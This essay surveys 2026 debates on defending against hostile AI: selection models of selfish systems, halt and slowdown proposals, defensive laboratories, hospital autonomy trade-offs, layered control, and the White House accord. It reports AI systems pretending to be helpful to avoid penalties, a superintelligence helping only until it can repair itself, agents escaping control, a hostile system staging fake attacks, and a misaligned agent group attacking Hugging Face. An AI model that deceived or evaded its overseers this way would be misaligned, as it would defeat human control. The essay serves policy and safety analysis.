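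Lo and Zhao chose the starting conditions that produced the 52%, and nobody has measured most of the quantities involved, so the figure isn't a forecast. They also assume that AI systems don't plan ahead, but a superintelligence could help people until it had built its own means of repair and then stop.

Lo and Zhao also consider punishing selfish systems by restricting how many copies they can make. Suppose being helpful reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending to be helpful by 15% and escaping human control by 20%, and inspectors misjudge one system in ten. A penalty that removes less than about 12% of a system's copies is too weak to offset the advantage of being selfish. Above about 56%, systems do better by pretending to help than by helping, because inspectors sometimes punish truly helpful systems by mistake and the pretenders have given up some growth to avoid that risk.

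Even a well-chosen penalty works only while people control which systems make copies. Suppose they lose that control, people restore helpful and selfish systems equally often, breakdowns are rare, and helping reduces a system's growth by 5% per cycle. After 50 cycles, or roughly one human generation, the ratio of fully helpful to selfish systems would typically fall to about 8% of its starting value. Lo and Zhao therefore urge people to set up reliable ways to identify and reward helpful systems before losing that control.

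## What people would have to decide for themselves

Someone has to set up the rewards that Lo and Zhao recommend, pay for them and decide which AI systems have earned them. AI that defends people needs the same kind of planning, and Premise 5 holds that people should build and keep it deliberately. Some people who fear AI think nobody should build such systems, while others expect protection to arrive without a plan.

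Deliberate defence is protection that people plan, pay for and command, such as a town's fire brigade. A town could instead rely on the market, expecting builders to use brick because buyers dislike houses that burn. People could rely on something similar with AI if companies competed to sell safer systems, or if rival AI systems exposed one another.

The computer scientist Ramez Naam comes close to this view in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026). He wants powerful AI to be widely available because he thinks concentrated power is the greatest risk, and he hopes people will use their AI systems to check one another's. When an interviewer asked what would change his mind, he said it would be coming to believe that one AI model could pose a material risk of extinction by itself. So he disputes premise 5 mostly because he disputes premises 1 and 2.

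Markets also underpay for some kinds of protection that everybody wants. Suppose watching for rogue agents on rented servers would cost $50 million a year and save each of 100 companies $2 million. Together they would save $200 million, but no company would pay for it alone. A bank will buy a monitor for its own payments agent because the bank keeps the benefit. Somebody has to organise the shared protection, probably with public money.

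### Whether to halt or defend

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone think an aggressive enough policy response could still prevent that. They want governments to act before anyone builds one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to slow down without stopping. He gave two reasons in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a misaligned group of agents might behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

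His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order.

1. Outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company, with roughly the access that employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

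Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He also expects well-made AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse, which is close to premise 5. He has a commercial interest in this answer, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.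 But he says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risk very small. He adds that a company racing to superintelligence to set a good example also gives its competitors a reason to race. In lectures published with Wiblin, Paul Christiano says people should probably slow AI development now, until they have the security and institutions they would need to slow it sharply later.

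Both a halt and a slowdown need someone to enforce them. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a moratorium on building new AI data centres until the United States has strong safeguards. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) argues that this would give rival countries a dangerous advantage. Rival countries can make the same argument. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

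A government that agreed to slow down would want to know whether the other side had slowed down too. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. They add that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements, though each side would then have to trust the monitor.

Researchers have suggested several ways to make a slowdown enforceable. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a scheme where developers stop work when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The weakest version relies on public pressure. In another, developers agree among themselves to pause. In a third, they let one auditor test all their models, and in the fourth, the law requires them to test and pause.

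AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would have auditors check that companies spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety, much as Barak wants. An auditor may struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. The proposal would therefore require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from that share, so a company that used it to build a stronger model would be giving the work to its competitors.

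Whether a halt is safer than a defence depends on how often someone would evade the halt and how often defenders would fail. Suppose that without a halt there is a 50% chance that someone builds a hostile superintelligence, and that defenders would stop it 60% of the time. The chance of disaster is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, so a halt with no defenders is safer only if the chance that someone evades it and builds a hostile superintelligence is below 20%. If defenders would succeed only 5% of the time, the chance of disaster without a halt is 47.5%, and even a halt that failed one time in three would be safer.

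People could also choose both a halt and some defence, because someone might evade the halt. As an invented example, if the chance of evasion is 15% and weaker defenders can stop a third of the resulting systems, the chance of disaster falls to 10%.

A slowdown could also help defenders whose work depends on people. By November, after seven months, volunteers and other maintainers had patched about one in eight of the software flaws Anthropic had reported to them. At that rate, they would need about four more years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. An extra year or two would therefore help only if somebody also paid for faster repairs.

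### Who would command the defenders

Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* proposed a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies as a "Plan B" in case regulation failed to prevent a rogue AI. Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the laboratories. The laboratories' only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI, and their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance.

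An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set safety standards and perhaps pool their computers. Bengio would link it to a global institution such as the United Nations, partly to keep a few rich countries from holding all the power. The laboratories would share some safety methods with every country, including those outside the network.

He gives reasons for keeping the work independent of both companies and governments. An AI that can't act by itself is safer but has fewer commercial uses, so a company would be tempted to build something riskier. A government might use the AI against its political opponents. If there were several laboratories, and one produced a hostile system or was in a country that stopped being a democracy, the others would have AI of comparable strength.

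The laboratories would share their progress with each other but keep their defensive methods secret from outsiders, so that a hostile system couldn't study them. But laboratories that share methods may also share blind spots, so their defenders could all fail together. Each additional laboratory also increases the risk of a leak. If ten laboratories each had a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%.

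Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a less centralised approach that he calls defensive acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, preferably ones that don't put one authority in charge. This is still deliberate defence, because people choose what to speed up. Premise 4 isn't a problem for an air filter, since it can't turn against the people it protects, but it also can't find and stop a hostile system.

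An AI defender that did everything asked by the people it answers to could still be a disaster for everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, has warned that whoever commands superintelligences could control a country. A dictator today needs soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse his orders, but he might not need them if he had an obedient superintelligence. Amodei has called companies in his own industry a risk, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), because they control large data centres and have the most expertise in using the models.

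A dispute in 2026 showed how hard it is to agree on who should command a defending AI. Anthropic refused to sign a contract with the US Department of Defense unless the department promised not to use its AI for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Reason quotes an official who objected to a supplier that wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". The department labelled Anthropic a threat to the supply chain, and Anthropic sued. It would be uncomfortable to have a defending AI commanded by an unelected company or by a government that wanted to spy on its citizens.

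People could divide command of a defensive AI among several officials. Suppose any one official has a 10% chance of abusing sole control of it. If three of five officials must agree before the AI acts, and their chances of abusing the power are independent, the chance that at least three would do so is under 1%. Dividing command needn't slow the response, either. If each official has an 80% chance of answering the phone in time, at least three of the five will answer 94% of the time. But if one president appoints all five, their decisions might not be independent, and they might abuse the power together.

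### How much an AI could do without asking

An attack may be over before anyone responds. Bomey and Sabin report that hackers and rogue agents already move faster than defences that rely on people alone.

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether its defending AI may shut down the network without asking the on-call engineer, who takes half an hour to examine an alarm. During a real attack, that delay lets the attacker spread and causes an extra 100 hours of disrupted care. If the AI instead shuts down the network immediately on a false alarm, staff lose access to records and test results for four hours while the engineer checks the network and reconnects it.

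The hospital suffers one real attack a year, and the engineer always recognises a false alarm. The table compares the hours lost each year. In its last column, the attacker is faster, and the same half-hour delay leads to 400 lost hours.

| False alarms a year | AI acts at once | AI waits, ordinary attacker | AI waits, fast attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 hours | 100 hours | 400 hours |
| 50 | 200 hours | 100 hours | 400 hours |
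| 150 | 600 hours | 100 hours | 400 hours |

Against the ordinary attacker, the hospital should let the AI act alone if it raises fewer than 25 false alarms a year, even though it could then be wrong 24 times for every time it was right. Against the fast attacker, the limit rises to 100. So as attacks get faster, a hospital has reason to give more authority to an AI even if its accuracy hasn't improved.

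Hours are a crude measure, since four hours without blood results might kill a patient, but the same time without the billing system would only be an inconvenience. The table also leaves out the possibility that a hostile system knows about the arrangement and stages harmless activity that looks like an attack, so that the defender does the damage. With three staged attacks a week, the hospital would lose 624 hours a year, over six times what it would lose by waiting during the real attack.

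Giving the AI less power would reduce both problems. The hospital could let it isolate a few computers while bedside equipment keeps running, and require the engineer to confirm or reverse the decision. If this still contained a real attack and reduced the time lost to a false alarm to 15 minutes, the hospital could tolerate 400 false alarms a year. The engineer would have to be able to reconnect the computers even if the AI disagreed.

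Nobody can reverse a nuclear launch in this way. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race to build AI would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Several countries have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision to launch. Automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Leaders could also rely too heavily on an AI's advice without recognising that an adversary might have manipulated it.

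Competition can take the decision away from people who would prefer to be careful. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which Bengio co-wrote in 2023, describes companies, governments and armies that cut back on human checks because the checks are expensive and their rivals have stopped doing them. A hospital can keep its engineer because it doesn't matter if the hospital across town reacts faster. But a faster enemy is a danger to an army, so the army may need an agreement with that enemy before it can safely wait for a person.

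### What to keep free of AI

Some protection should work even if the defending AI fails or changes sides. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for four layers of defence. The examples in the table apply them to the hospital.

| Layer | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Change the AI system itself so that it is less likely to cause harm | Train the scheduling agent not to open medical records |
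| Control | Restrict and watch the system from outside | Run the agent without internet access and monitor what it does |
| Downstream defences | Protect whatever a harmful system might attack | Patch the network and use AI to detect intruders |
| Resilience | Limit the damage from a successful attack and recover | Keep paper charts and a plan for restoring vital machines |

Kapoor and Narayanan think developers have relied too much on alignment, and that extra money would probably do more good if spent on control. They say known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and admit they were too confident that companies would take such basic precautions. Neither alignment nor control helps against people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, so hospitals and other possible victims need the other two layers as well.

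Their argument is about specific risks such as cyberattacks, and they reject the assumption that a rogue agent is bound to be catastrophic. Someone who accepts premise 2 will expect less from the last layer. Paper charts can keep a hospital running for a week, but they won't defeat a superintelligence that intends to keep the network down permanently. They would still give people time to act without trusting any AI.

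The Hungarian news site Origo stresses in its summary of the four layers that people need to prepare these fallbacks before an attack. They also need to practise them. If a fifth of a hospital's staff leave each year and their replacements never learn the paper system, only about a third of the staff will know it after five years. The hospital would have to run drills on ordinary days, when the paper system is slower and seems pointless.

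People might also keep AI from controlling the power supply of data centres. Besides a switch, whoever is responsible for it needs a way to learn what is happening and to reach colleagues without relying on the systems they may have to switch off. They also need a rule for when to use the switch. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test when they found the agents' message board in June, but they didn't think the situation called for it.

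Cutting the power would also shut down the hospital's defending AI if it runs in the same data centre as the hostile system. Karnofsky's scenarios also suggest that cutting the power helps only while the hostile system has no other computers to run on.

### What people had set up by late 2026

Much of the pressure for a slowdown came from inside the companies. The think tank IFP reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that they didn't want a pause, only the option of slowing down later. IFP wants the United States to use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an international agreement to slow down.

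According to Amodei, by November Anthropic had begun working with evaluators inside the company, and the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. He outlined principles for a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace progress at the frontier and set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely.

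Nvidia's platform for monitoring and quarantining agents, announced in September, is closer to AI that defends people. Bomey and Sabin report that companies had also proposed a common way to report incidents and preserve records, which would give investigators something like an aircraft's flight recorder. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said everyone should hope that AI safety is an engineering problem, because otherwise "it's not solvable". A company that installs the platform will still have to decide when to quarantine an agent and who can release it. Like Bengio's guardrail, the platform can't reach an agent unless its owner has connected it.

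On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four commitments for each company:

- controls on its models during training and use, including controls to stop them from hacking
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
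- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Unlike Kapoor and Narayanan's layers, these four all concern how a company supervises its own models, so they mostly make premise 1 less likely to come true. They don't protect a hospital against a model from a company that didn't sign, or give it a plan for recovering from an attack.

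Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor, although the signatories also promised to meet regularly and develop standards. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting but didn't sign. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, though it allows for its commitments to become law later.
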